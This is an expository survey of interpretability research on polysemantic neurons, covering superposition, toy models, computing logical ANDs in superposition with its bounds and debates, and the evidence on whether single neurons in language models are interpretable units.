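A neuron can seem to respond to unrelated things when it doesn't. Barez and colleagues call a neuron polysemantic only if it is strongly active for two distinct concepts and changing its activation affects the model's behaviour for both. A list of the texts that activate a neuron most can't establish the effect on behaviour. It can also mislead about whether the concepts are distinct, because a neuron that fires on "bank" in both of its senses may only be detecting the word. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*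 (2026) examined neurons that standard scores flag as polysemantic, using inputs with ambiguous words. In about 57% of the pairs of inputs that activated such a neuron, the two inputs shared a word, so they were not evidence of different concepts. The share is presumably lower in ordinary text, where fewer words are ambiguous. A shared word also can't explain a neuron that responds to both Korean text and HTTP requests.

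### More features than dimensions

Suppose a network represents n features, with values f₁ to f_n, in a vector h that has only m entries. In the usual model of superposition, which Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, use throughout their survey, h is a weighted sum of directions:

h = Wf = f₁W₁ + f₂W₂ + … + f_nW_n

Column W_i of the matrix W is the direction of feature i. The simplest way to read the feature back is to take the dot product of h with W_i. If every direction has length 1, this gives

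W_i · h = f_i + Σ_{j≠i} (W_i · W_j) f_j

The sum on the right is interference, the amount that other active features add to the reading. It is zero if all the directions are perpendicular, but a space with m dimensions has room for only m perpendicular directions. When n is larger than m, some directions must overlap.

The overlaps can be small. For n features in a layer of m neurons, Shi and colleagues give a lower bound of √((n − m)/(m(n − 1))) on the largest overlap. The bound is 0.017 for a layer with 3,072 neurons, as in GPT-2 Small, and ten times as many features. If the overlaps were close to this bound, each active feature would add or subtract about 2% of its value when we read another one. With 100 other features active at a value of 1, the total would typically be about 0.17 if the signs were random, but 1.7 if they all agreed, which is more than the value of the feature we want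 to read if that is also 1. Superposition therefore works best when features are sparse, meaning that few are active at once.

The smallest example has two features and one dimension. Let f₁ and f₂ be independent, each equal to 1 with probability p and otherwise 0, and give them opposite directions, so that h = f₁ − f₂. To read them back, use ReLU(h) for f₁ and ReLU(−h) for f₂:

| f₁, f₂ | h | Reading | Probability |
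|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0, 0 | (1 − p)² |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 1, 0 | p(1 − p) |
| 0, 1 | −1 | 0, 1 | p(1 − p) |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0, 0 (wrong) | p² |

The reading fails only when both features are active. The mean squared error for each feature is therefore p², and its variance is p(1 − p), which gives

R² = 1 − p²/(p(1 − p)) = 1 − p/(1 − p)

This is 0.89 when p is 0.1 and 0.99 when p is 0.01, and it approaches 1 as the features become rarer.

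A linear decoder can't do this. The best linear estimate of f₁ is p + h/2, and its R² is ½ however rare the features are. Each feature contributes half the variance of h, and a linear function of h can't separate the two contributions. When only feature 2 is active, the linear decoder estimates f₁ at about −0.5, whereas ReLU would set the negative reading to zero. Shi and colleagues conclude from this that a poor score from a linear probe doesn't prove that a feature is missing.

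Storing both features in the one dimension also gives a lower total squared error than storing only f₁, whenever p is below ½. The error is 2p² when both are stored, and p when only f₁ is stored and f₂ is always decoded as absent.

### The toy models

Researchers had speculated about superposition for some years before Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, produced it in small networks whose feature directions anyone could inspect. Each experiment had the same basic steps:

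1. Generate random inputs f with n features. Each feature is zero with probability S and otherwise takes a value between 0 and 1.
2. Compress the input to m numbers, h = Wf.
3. Reconstruct it as f′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b).
4. Train W and b to minimise Σ I_i (f_i − f′_i)², where I_i is the importance that the researchers assign to feature i.

With five features of different importance and two dimensions, the outcome depended on sparsity:

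| Share of zeros | What the trained network did |
|---|---|
| 0% | Gave the two most important features perpendicular directions and dropped the other three |
| 80% | Stored the four most important features as two pairs of opposite directions and dropped the fifth |
| 90% | Stored all five as a pentagon |

A version without the ReLU always kept the m most important features and dropped the rest, regardless of sparsity.

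The loss function explains the difference. When exactly one feature is active, with a value of 1, the loss summed over the choice of that feature is

Σ_i I_i (1 − ReLU(‖W_i‖² + b_i))² + Σ_{i≠j} I_j ReLU(W_i · W_j + b_j)²

The first part falls as the network represents more features. The second is the error caused by interference between features. ReLU removes the error from negative overlaps, and a negative bias can cancel small positive overlaps. Without ReLU, every overlap adds error, and Elhage and colleagues show that this error always outweighs the gain from representing an extra feature.

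In a pentagon, each direction has an overlap of −0.81 with two of the others and 0.31 with the remaining two. ReLU removes the negative interference. The network could also remove all of the positive interference by lengthening each direction to a squared length of 1.45 and setting every bias to −0.45. It would then reconstruct a feature value of 1 exactly, but would reconstruct 0.5 as 0.28. The trained networks learned slightly negative biases, which remove some of the positive interference and shrink small values less.

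All of this assumes that only one feature is active at a time, which is usually true when features are sparse. If five features are each zero 90% of the time, about 80% of the inputs that contain any feature contain just one.

To study the geometry, Elhage and colleagues trained networks with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions. The features settled into small groups, with each group perpendicular to the others:

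| Shape | Features | Dimensions | Dimensions per feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | 3/4 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | 2/3 |
| Opposite pair | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 2/5 |
| Square antiprism | 8 | 3 | 3/8 |

Elhage and colleagues suspected that these tidy shapes were partly a quirk of their set-up, and later work supports this. *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022) analyses a toy model with a quadratic activation, in which large blocks of features share dimensions instead of forming small shapes. In both models, the most important features get a dimension each, the least important get none, and those in between share dimensions under the right conditions. In the quadratic model, sharing is worthwhile only if a feature's distribution has heavier tails than a Gaussian (a kurtosis above 3). A feature that is either on or off, and usually off, must be on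 less than about 21% of the time to meet this condition.

Which features share a neuron also depends on how often they occur together. In the toy models, features that always appeared together tended to get perpendicular directions, while features that never appeared together tended to get opposite ones. If language models behave similarly, features that share a neuron should be unrelated. For example, Korean text and HTTP requests rarely occur at the same token, so interference between them would do little harm.

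But these experiments can't establish whether language models behave similarly. Elhage and colleagues chose the features, their sparsity and their importance, and the network only had to copy them. A language model has to predict text without being given a list of features. Copying existing features is also easier than computing new ones, which is what an MLP layer is for. And in the basic set-up, the compressed vector h doesn't pass through an activation function, so its coordinates aren't neurons in the sense used for MLP layers. Elhage and colleagues call it "very unclear what to generalize to real networks".

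### Other ways to get a polysemantic neuron

A layer can have polysemantic neurons even when it has enough dimensions to give every feature its own. For example, two features with the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) each have their own neuron. Rotating both directions by 45 degrees gives (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71), so both neurons respond to both features. The directions are still perpendicular, so the features don't interfere, and rotating back recovers the original values exactly. Shi and colleagues therefore define superposition by the overlap between feature directions, not by what single neurons respond to.

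The residual stream has no privileged basis in theory, so we would expect its features to be rotated relative to its coordinate axes. The neurons of an MLP layer do form a privileged basis, which makes training more likely to align features with individual neurons but doesn't guarantee it.

A neuron can also come to represent more than one feature by accident. *What Causes Polysemanticity?* (Lecomte, Thaman et al., 2024) studies a toy model much like the one above, but with at least as many neurons as features and a penalty that pushes each feature onto a single neuron. The neuron that best matches a feature at the random start of training usually ends up representing it. Sometimes the same neuron is the best match for two features and can end up representing both.

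In a layer with m neurons, any two features have a 1/m chance of starting with the same best match, and n features form about n²/2 pairs. In half of these collisions, the features have the same sign on the neuron and interfere until one of them moves elsewhere. In the rest, they have opposite signs, so ReLU can separate them and training leaves both there. The expected number of polysemantic neurons is therefore about n²/4m. For 256 features, the formula gives 64 with 256 neurons and 4 with 4,096 neurons, and the trained networks followed it fairly closely. The layer would need more than 16,000 neurons to bring the expected number below one.

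In these experiments every input contained a single feature, so a shared neuron never caused an error. If features sometimes occurred together, sharing could cause errors, and training might undo more of the collisions. Lecomte and colleagues also found that noise in the neurons can have the same effect as the penalty, so accidental sharing doesn't depend on one training method.

Bricken and colleagues found another cause in the loss function used to train language models. Suppose a model has one neuron that is either on or off, and exactly one of four equally common features, A, B, C and D, is present at a time. Each feature determines a different next token. If the neuron fires only for A, the model predicts perfectly when A is present and otherwise has to guess among three tokens, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3 = 0.82. With a polysemantic neuron that fires for both A and B, the model always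 has to guess between two tokens, but its average loss is lower, at ln 2 = 0.69.

This depends on using cross-entropy loss. With squared error, the two options tie at 0.5. Bricken and colleagues also tested the idea on real models by forcing activations to be very sparse, in the extreme case allowing only one neuron to be active at a time. Superposition is impossible in that case, yet many neurons still had no clear interpretation.

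### Why the neurons alone can't settle it

All four causes would produce the same list of unrelated texts for a neuron. They differ in properties of the whole layer:

| Cause | More features than neurons? | Do feature directions overlap? | Can the features be told apart? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superposition | Yes | Yes | Yes, if few are active |
| Rotation | No | No | Yes |
| Accidental sharing | No | Yes | Yes, if few are active |
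| Ambiguity under cross-entropy | Possibly | Yes, they coincide | No |

Overlapping directions are not enough to show that a layer represents more features than it has dimensions, because accidental sharing also produces them. Shi and colleagues argue that recovering more features from a layer's activations than the layer has dimensions would be convincing evidence, because the layer must then be storing them in superposition.

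This is easy to check in a toy model, because the researchers know the features and can read their directions from W. Nobody has a list of a language model's true features, so researchers have to estimate them, usually with a sparse autoencoder. But the researcher chooses in advance how many features the autoencoder learns, so learning more features than there are neurons is not evidence that the model itself has more features than neurons. Barez and colleagues add that such methods can find interpretable features even where there is no superposition.

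The causes also call for different remedies. If neurons are polysemantic because of rotation, the right change of axes would give each feature its own axis. If the cause is accidental sharing, a different random start would give different combinations of features, and a wider layer would have fewer of them. If the cause is superposition, no change of axes can separate all the features, and a wider layer may just store more of them.

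### An attempt to design superposition away

Shortly before the toy models, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, tried to build language models whose neurons would have single meanings. They replaced GELU with a function they called SoLU:

SoLU(z) = z · softmax(z)

Here z is the vector of all pre-activations in the layer, and softmax turns it into positive shares that add up to 1. Each pre-activation is multiplied by its own share, so large values suppress small ones. For example, (4, 1, 4, 1) becomes roughly (2, 0, 2, 0). This also penalises spreading a feature over many neurons. A feature on a single neuron, such as (4, 0, 0, 0), stays almost unchanged, while one spread evenly over four, (1, 1, 1, 1), shrinks to a quarter of its size.

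SoLU alone made neurons much easier to interpret, but the models performed only as well as ordinary models 30% to 50% smaller. Adding a normalisation step (LayerNorm) after SoLU removed this loss in performance. In blinded tests of the version with LayerNorm, people could quickly find a clear explanation for 60% of neurons, compared with 35% in ordinary models, although the gain was smaller in the largest models.

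The normalisation step seems to have restored some of the superposition along with the performance. For example, SoLU shrinks a feature spread over two of four neurons, as (1, 1, 0, 0), to about (0.37, 0.37, 0, 0). LayerNorm then subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, which gives (1, 1, −1, −1), the same result as without the shrinking. The rest of the model receives the feature at full strength, but a researcher looking at the activations before LayerNorm sees only small values that are easy to ignore. Elhage and colleagues found evidence of this in their models and concluded that SoLU may make some features easier to interpret while hiding others.

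Elhage and colleagues considered the results moderate evidence for superposition. If rotation were the only cause of polysemantic neurons, aligning features with neurons should not have hurt performance in the long run. The lost performance fits superposition better, but it could also have come from SoLU changing the scale of the activations, which can make training less effective. They had originally added LayerNorm to fix that problem.

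### A sparse language model and its compressed copy

*Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) is the closest test on real text so far. It trained small five-layer language models on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories written by GPT-4. The main model has 8,192 ReLU neurons in each MLP layer, 32 times the dimension of its residual stream. For each token, each MLP layer keeps its eight largest activations and sets the rest to zero. This removes the small activations that could still carry features under SoLU.

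They then scored 100 randomly chosen neurons for interpretability. GPT-4o-mini described each neuron from the texts that activated it most. Using only this description, it had to sort 20 new examples into ten that activated the neuron and ten that didn't. Guessing would score 0.5 on average.

| Model | Neurons per layer | Active per token | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse | 8,192 | 8 | 0.866 |
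| Dense, same width | 8,192 | No limit | 0.667 |
| Dense, same loss | 1,024 | No limit | 0.605 |
| Dense, narrow | 256 | No limit | 0.565 |

The sparse model's neurons are clearly easier to describe. But the ten active examples were chosen in proportion to activation strength, so the score is weaker evidence about weak activations, where earlier studies found more mixing of meanings. The sparse model also needed eight times as many neurons to match the loss of the dense model, which had 1,024.

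The result is more encouraging than that of Bricken and colleagues, who concluded that sparse activations don't make neurons monosemantic. The two results may be compatible, because children's stories involve fewer concepts than general web text, and a score of 0.866 doesn't rule out some polysemantic neurons. A description that lists two unrelated uses of a neuron could also score well.

The dense model of the same width had eight times as many neurons as the narrower dense model, but its score was only 0.667, compared with 0.605. If neurons were polysemantic only because there were too few of them, the wider model should have scored much higher. Either it used its extra neurons to represent more features, as the superposition hypothesis would allow, or something other than a shortage of neurons keeps dense models hard to interpret.

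Korznikov and colleagues next used the sparse model to watch polysemanticity appear. They took its middle MLP layer, the teacher, and trained a dense layer with 1,024 neurons, the student, to produce the same outputs from the same inputs. The student copied the teacher fairly well, with a normalised squared error of 0.078. Because the teacher's neurons mostly have a clear meaning, they can serve as a list of known features, which ordinary language models lack. (The same property makes the model useful for testing sparse autoencoders and transcoders.)

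To see which student neurons represented each teacher neuron, the researchers averaged the student's activations over all tokens on which that teacher neuron was active. About 20 student neurons accounted for 80% of the total. Conversely, about 150 teacher neurons accounted for 80% of what activated a typical student neuron. Student neuron 310, for example, drew on four teacher neurons with unrelated roles. One responds to "own" and promotes names of body parts, another responds to "they" and promotes verbs, and the other two respond to "together" and "upon".

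Most of the difference between 20 student neurons per teacher neuron and 150 teacher neurons per student neuron follows from the widths of the layers. As Korznikov and colleagues point out, if each of the 8,192 teacher neurons connects to 20 of the 1,024 student neurons, each student neuron must connect to 160 teacher neurons on average. The more important finding is that each teacher neuron's effect is concentrated in about 2% of the student neurons, which is far more concentrated than in a random baseline.

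Even that number is hard to interpret exactly, because eight teacher neurons are active on each token. When a student neuron responds to one of them, the averaging attributes part of that response to the other seven. This also weakens the finding that teacher neurons which often fire together map to similar sets of student neurons. Two teacher neurons that are active on many of the same tokens will have similar averages whether or not the student stores them in the same place. In the toy models, features that occurred together tended to be kept apart, and this measurement can't show whether the student does the opposite.

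The weights provide separate evidence. For each student neuron, Korznikov and colleagues averaged the read vectors of the teacher neurons, weighting each by its share in that student neuron, and did the same for the write vectors. The averages had a cosine similarity of about 0.60 with the student's vectors, compared with 0.15 when they shuffled the pairing. So a polysemantic neuron's weights are to a considerable extent a blend of the weights of the simpler neurons it replaces, though much of each vector remains unexplained.

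The experiment shows that compressing a wide, sparse layer into a narrow, dense one is enough to produce polysemantic neurons, even with features learned from real text. Cross-entropy can't be the reason here, because the student was trained only on squared error. Accidental sharing is harder to rule out. Korznikov and colleagues don't report results for a dense student with 8,192 neurons, which would have had room for every teacher neuron. If its neurons had also turned out polysemantic, compression could not be the whole explanation.

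They also don't report whether the teacher's activations can be recovered from the student's. The teacher's output has only 256 dimensions, so the student could copy it well without keeping all 8,192 features distinct. Shi and colleagues' definition of superposition requires that the features remain recoverable, so the student's neurons might blend features without storing all of them.

A more basic difference from this experiment is that a language model in ordinary training has no wide, sparse layer to copy. It learns its features and their arrangement together, from next-token prediction, and no one has shown that the result resembles a compressed version of a larger network.

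## Can a layer compute more features than it has neurons?

The toy models of superposition store and recover features that their input already contains. An MLP layer also has to compute new ones. Suppose the residual stream has one direction for "this text is in French" and another for "this is a legal document". If a later layer needs a feature for "French legal document", some earlier layer has to combine the two.

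A single ReLU neuron can compute whether two features are both present. If a and b are each 1 when their feature is present and 0 when it is absent, ReLU(a + b − 1) is 1 when both are present and 0 otherwise. A linear map can't do this, because it can't make the effect of one feature depend on another.

A set of m features has m(m − 1)/2 pairs, so computing the AND of every pair with one neuron each would take 499,500 neurons for 1,000 features. Overlapping directions let a layer store more features than it has dimensions, but each AND also needs a nonlinear step, which only the neurons provide. To compute in superposition, producing more new features than it has neurons, a layer must therefore have each neuron contribute to several of them.

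### Sharing neurons between ANDs

Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, proved that such sharing is possible when few features are active at once. In their "universal AND" task, a linear readout of the neurons must give the AND of every pair of features. The error must stay below a tolerance ε for every input with at most s active features. Their construction has three steps:

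1. Connect each of n neurons to a random subset of the features. Each connection has weight 1 and exists with probability p.
2. Give every neuron a bias of −1, so that it fires only if at least two of its features are active.
3. To read off "a AND b", average the activations of all neurons connected to both a and b.

Take 1,000 features, 10,000 neurons and p = 0.1. Each feature then connects to about 1,000 neurons. Any two features share about 100 neurons, any three share about 10, and any four share about one. The readout for "a AND b" averages the 100 neurons that a and b share:

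| Active features | What the 100 neurons do | Reading | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| a and b | All output 1 | 1 | 1 |
| a, b and c | 90 output 1, and 10 output 2 | 1.1 | 1 |
| a and c | 10 output 1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| c and d | 1 outputs 1 | 0.01 | 0 |

The error comes from other active features that share neurons with the pair. When a is active and b is not, each additional active feature raises the reading by about p. Ten of them bring the reading to about 1, the same as for a true AND, so the method depends on sparse inputs. The table shows only average errors. There are half a billion ways to choose a pair and a third feature, and by chance the largest error among them is more than three times the typical one.

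Making the layer four times as wide and halving p keeps 100 neurons per pair but halves the leak. The error therefore shrinks like 1/√n, and a tolerance of ε requires a width proportional to 1/ε². Hänni and colleagues set p = log²m/√n and prove that a width of Õ(1/ε²) is enough for any fixed s. Here Õ(1/ε²) means at most a constant times 1/ε² times a power of log m. The required width therefore grows only like a power of log m, while the number of ANDs grows like m².

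However, that power is the eighth, and Shi and colleagues point out that log₂⁸m is about 25 billion for a million features. A tolerance of 0.1 multiplies this by 100, which gives more neurons than there are pairs of features (500 billion). The theorem shows how the width grows, but it can't be used to estimate how many neurons a real layer would need. The example with 10,000 neurons needs far fewer neurons partly because it accepts errors of 0.3 or more.

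In a transformer, the input features overlap in the residual stream, so the neurons receive noisy versions of them. Hänni and colleagues' theorem for this case gives a width of Õ(√m/ε²), although they give a larger one, Õ(m^(2/3)), in their abstract. Both widths are far smaller than the number of pairs.

Errors also build up when one such layer feeds another, so Hänni and colleagues insert error-correction layers that push readings back towards 0 and 1. A network of width Õ(m^(2/3)s²) and depth 2L can then emulate a logical circuit with L layers of m gates, on nearly all inputs that keep the circuit sparse. Shi and colleagues describe the argument for this result as a proof sketch with draft material.

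### How many neurons are necessary?

Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, proved the first lower bounds on the neurons and parameters needed to compute in superposition. For a broad class of problems that includes pairwise ANDs, computing m′ features requires Ω(√(m′ log m′)) neurons and Ω(m′ log m′) parameters, where Ω(x) means at least a constant times x. A network with n neurons can therefore compute at most O(n²/log n) features. Storing m′ features without computing them can take as few as O(log m′) neurons, so the number of stored features can grow exponentially with the number of neurons.

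The proof counts the ordered lists of m′ ANDs that one network design must be able to compute when only its parameters change. Different lists need different parameter settings, and b bits of parameters allow only 2^b settings. A fixed set of m′ ANDs can be ordered in m′! ways, so b must be at least log₂(m′!), which grows like m′ log m′.

For a million ANDs, this comes to about 18.5 million bits. At 16 bits per parameter, that is about 1.2 million parameters, or one square matrix connecting about 1,075 neurons to 1,075 others. The same reasoning gives the general bound on neurons if the network consists of a constant number of n × n matrices with a constant number of bits per parameter.

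The bound still holds if the network is allowed some mistakes. Adler and Shavit pick out a large group of lists whose correct outputs differ on many inputs, like the words of an error-correcting code. A network that is wrong on a small enough share of inputs can't use the same parameters for two of these lists. If errors are allowed and the order of the outputs doesn't matter, the bound drops to Ω(m′) bits.

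Adler and Shavit also give a construction that computes any list of m′ ANDs with O(√m′ · log m′) neurons and O(m′ log²m′) parameters. Ignoring constants, the number of neurons is within a factor of √(log m′) of the lower bound, and this factor is about 4.5 for a million features. The result is exact when at most two inputs are active. Allowing v active inputs multiplies the width by O(v2^v log m), so the width grows quickly for denser inputs.

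Adler and Shavit also wire the layer differently from Hänni and colleagues. They give each output its own set of neurons, called an output channel, and connect both of that output's inputs to the set. Hänni and colleagues give each input its own random set of neurons and rely on chance overlaps between the sets. Output channels work well when each input takes part in few ANDs. For inputs that take part in many, Adler and Shavit go back to one set per input.

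| Task | Number of neurons |
|---|---|
| Store m′ features | O(log m′) |
| Compute any chosen list of m′ ANDs: lower bound | Ω(√(m′ log m′)) |
| Compute any chosen list of m′ ANDs: construction | O(√m′ · log m′) |
| Compute all ANDs of m separate inputs | Õ(1/ε²) |
| Compute all ANDs of m overlapping inputs | Õ(√m/ε²) |

The last two rows don't break the lower bound, even though √m is well below the square root of m′. All pairs of m inputs make about m²/2 outputs, so √m is roughly the fourth root of m′. But computing all pairs is one fixed task, so no parameters are needed to specify which ANDs to compute. That choice happens later, in the readout weights, which Hänni and colleagues don't include in the width.

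The m′ log m′ growth also appears in work on memorised facts. Hazy Research's *MLPs are Hebbian Memories* (2026) reports that an MLP needs on the order of F log F parameters to store F facts. The capacity of its hand-built MLPs is within a factor of 6 to 10 of that of trained ones.

### The dispute over compressed computation

These constructions show that suitable weights exist, but not that training finds them. In 2025, Braun and colleagues introduced a small network that seemed to learn such weights. It has 50 ReLU neurons and 100 inputs, and it must output the ReLU of every input. Most inputs are zero at any one time, and the others lie between −1 and 1. The obvious solution is to give 50 inputs a neuron each and ignore the rest. An ignored input has an average squared error of 1/6 when active, so the average over all inputs is 1/12, or about 0.083. The trained network had a lower error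 than this and responded to all 100 inputs in much the same way.

Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced the advantage to an accident in the design. The network first places its inputs along random, slightly overlapping directions in a residual stream with 1,000 dimensions. The residual connection carries them to the output, and reading them back mixes each input with a little of the others. The MLP can reduce the loss by correcting for this, so its real target is

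y = ReLU(x) + Mx

where the matrix M holds the unintended mixing. When Bhagat and colleagues set M to zero, the network no longer beat the obvious solution on sparse inputs. A network that had already learned with the mixing also fell back to the obvious solution's loss as soon as they continued training it without the mixing. If it had been computing 100 separate ReLUs, clean targets should have made the task easier.

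The advantage also grew with the size of M's entries, up to about 0.03. The neurons' read and write directions lay mostly in the 50 directions that matter most in M. The explanation is still incomplete, because weights that Bhagat and colleagues built from M alone did better than the obvious solution but worse than the trained network. Shi and colleagues also note that the curves come from single runs.

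Heimersheim, who worked on both of those studies, then helped train a version that does seem to compute in superposition. In *Compressed Computation under $L^4$ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) removed the residual connection, so that M is zero, and trained on the fourth power of the error instead of the square. Suppose a network can make errors of either 1 and 0 on two outputs or 0.8 on both. The first option has the lower squared error, 1 compared with 1.28, but the second has the lower fourth-power error, 0.82 compared with 1, so the new loss favours spreading the error.

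With squared error, the network again learned half of the functions and ignored the others. With the error raised to the fourth power, it learned all 100 about equally well. The strongest baseline without superposition, which handles half the inputs and adds a constant to the other outputs, had a loss about 26 times as high. Every exponent tested above 2, from 2.5 to 8, gave similarly even errors across the functions.

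They could also explain most of the solution. Each input has a code of five to seven neurons, to which it connects with weights of about 0.34. Its other weights are about −0.02. Each neuron belongs to the codes of 10 to 12 inputs. The output matrix is close to a scaled pseudoinverse of the input matrix, which means that it undoes the encoding as well as a linear map can. When Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim moved one input's activations onto the neurons of another input's code, the largest output was the second input's in every case. (They tested all pairs with codes of equal length.)

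Given the trained network's codes, a description with only three numbers (the weight inside a code, the weight outside it and the scale of the output) has 1.13 times the network's loss. Codes that were designed rather than learned do about as well, at 1.12 times, provided that no two overlap much, so the particular codes that training found are not important.

The computation is approximate, and for a positive input the output is on average only 0.81 times the correct value. Because the codes overlap, an active input leaks into the outputs of inactive ones, and smaller outputs reduce this leakage. The result also depends on the loss. Language models train with cross-entropy, and neither version of this experiment shows which kind of solution that loss would favour.

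Gibson's *neural networks learn bloom filters* (2026) used a more relevant loss, training a small ReLU network to minimise KL divergence. The network receives a weighted mixture of a few tokens, from a vocabulary much larger than its residual stream's dimension, and must give each of them equal probability. It learned a sparse binary code for every token, and its hidden layer approximately marks the positions used by any of the active codes. A Bloom filter, a standard way to store a set compactly, works the same way. It never misses a member, but it occasionally accepts an outsider whose positions all happen to be marked, and the trained network made the same kind of mistake. However, the network only had to identify which inputs were present, not combine them into new features, and Gibson says there is no evidence that large language models use Bloom filters.

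### What networks learn when the task is logic

In *Compressed Computation*, Newgas (2025) trained networks on the universal AND task. In the standard set-up, 1,000 neurons had to compute all 4,950 ANDs of 100 inputs, with three inputs active at a time. The network succeeded with some error. Every neuron reads every input, with a weight of about 0.1 for three quarters of the inputs and −0.25 for the rest, which differs from the method Hänni and colleagues had proposed.

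For any pair of inputs, the neurons fall into four groups, depending on the two weights. With a bias of 0.05 and no other active inputs, their activations are:

| Inputs | Both weights positive | Only the first positive | Only the second positive | Both negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 1, 0 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

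Adding the outer two columns, subtracting the middle two and multiplying by four gives 0, 0, 0 and 1, which is the AND. Other active inputs add noise, but the readout averages it over hundreds of neurons. By Newgas's approximate calculation, the variance of the error is of order s²/n. In the sparse construction, the variance shrinks only like 1/√n, because each readout averages a small fraction of the neurons. The dense version is therefore better when few inputs are active. Training produced the dense version even when there were enough neurons to give each AND its own neuron.

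With ten or more active inputs, training tended to produce degenerate solutions, especially when there were no more neurons than inputs. One such solution output 0.4 times the sum of the two inputs. Newgas used a squared-error loss, weighted so that the rare case of two active inputs counted as much as the common ones. So squared error doesn't always prevent neurons from being shared, and Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim's result may be specific to their task.

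Adler and Shavit had asked whether training would ever discover output channels like theirs. *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation* (Adler, Alistarh and Shavit, 2025) found that it does, and calls the pattern feature channel coding. One of the paper's networks has 16 inputs, 16 neurons and a single output, which should be "true" if both inputs in at least one of eight pairs are active. Inputs 3 and 11, one of these pairs, both have positive weights on neurons 0, 4, 6, 10, 12 and 15. Inputs 9 and 13, another pair, both have positive weights on neurons 0, 6, 8 and 14. These neurons have negative biases, so each computes a rough AND.

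Neuron 4 responds to four pairs, so its activation alone doesn't identify which pair is present. It also responds to inputs 3 and 4, which are not a pair. But those inputs overlap on only two of the neurons that count as evidence for "true", and neuron 3, which counts as evidence against, cancels the remaining signal. The codes are regular enough that Adler and colleagues could usually recover the whole formula from the first layer's weights by matching each input with the one whose weights had the most similar absolute values.

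This is good evidence that training finds output channels, but not that it finds computation in superposition. The network has twice as many neurons as ANDs, so it could have used one neuron for each. Adler and colleagues suggest that training is more likely to end up with overlapping codes instead because there are many more ways to solve the task with them.

A harder version of the task used 32 inputs and clauses that require four inputs at once. With 16, 32 or 64 neurons, errors began when there were about as many clauses as neurons. Counting the available weights explains this. About half of the neurons provide evidence for "true", and each has positive weights on about half of the inputs. A complete code entry uses four of those weights.

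In a network with 32 neurons and 32 inputs, the 16 neurons that provide evidence for "true" have about 256 positive weights in total. That is enough for 64 entries, or two per clause if there are 32 clauses. The networks began making errors when the average fell below about 1.5 to 2 entries per clause, and they had no other method to use. Adler and colleagues acknowledge that these networks don't really achieve superposition. They add that networks could handle many more clauses when each clause had only two inputs, because entries can then share more weights.

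### Available is not the same as used

A linear readout can recover an AND from a layer that was never trained to compute it. When Newgas froze the first layer at random weights and trained only the readout, the readout weights followed a similar pattern, and learning the first layer reduced the loss only by a constant factor. Hänni and colleagues proved more generally that a layer with random Gaussian weights, no biases and Õ(1/ε²) neurons allows a linear readout of every pairwise AND on sparse inputs. Neurons whose weights on a and b have the same sign respond more strongly when both are present than neurons whose weights have opposite signs, and the difference between the two groups gives the AND.

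A linear probe may find "French legal document" in a language model's activations even though the model never uses that feature. Hänni and colleagues caution that the same may be true of features that sparse autoencoders find. To show that a layer computes a feature for a purpose, researchers have to change the feature and see whether later layers respond.

Error correction is a more indirect test. A network that repeatedly computes in superposition needs to remove small errors, so slightly changing its activations should have little effect on its output. Hänni and colleagues cite experiments that found this effect in GPT-2 Small, and call them weak evidence. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) also cites perturbation experiments on large language models from *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (2026). But removing noise would also help a network that only stores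 features in superposition, so these experiments can't show how many new features a layer computes.

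## Are single neurons usable units in language models?

Small networks can learn to compute more features than they have neurons, but nobody has shown how much of this happens in a language model. Researchers studying a particular model can ask the more practical questions of whether a few neurons account for a prediction and whether a short description accounts for a neuron's behavior. Either can be true without the other, and the recent papers that defend neurons have stronger evidence for the first.

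### Why researchers gave up on neurons

Bricken and colleagues' neuron that responds to citations, dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text was typical. Cammarata reports in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the median neuron in the same small model scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability, because the rater could not form any hypothesis about it. A 2023 OpenAI project that Cammarata started used a language model to explain neurons and found about 1.7% of them interpretable by its most generous measure. Features from sparse autoencoders and transcoders score higher in automated tests. Shabalin and Piotrowski consider this a large part of why researchers switched to them.

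A shared theme among the texts that activate a neuron most is weak evidence that the model uses the neuron as a unit. Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021) found that, judged by such texts, random directions in BERT's activation space looked about as coherent as its neurons. Similar texts have similar activations, so the texts furthest along almost any direction tend to have something in common. Better evidence comes from changing specific neurons and comparing the effect with that of changing random ones.

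### What a few neurons can detect

Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, measured how many neurons it takes to detect a property of the text. They trained linear classifiers that could use only k neurons, for different values of k. They found clear cases where one neuron did nearly as well as many, which means it held most of the information, and others where accuracy kept rising with k, which means the information was spread across neurons.

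Shabalin and Piotrowski later ran such classifiers on 113 tasks, using either a layer's most active neurons or the features of a transcoder. The neurons did at least as well overall in all eight comparisons, which covered Gemma, Qwen and Llama models. The transcoders did consistently better only at detecting bigrams, which are pairs of adjacent words or tokens.

Shabalin and Piotrowski tested 1,500 bigrams from web text. The neurons had an average AUC of 0.988, where 1 is perfect. But the one text that activated each chosen unit most contained the target bigram for 75.6% of the transcoder features and for almost none of the neurons.

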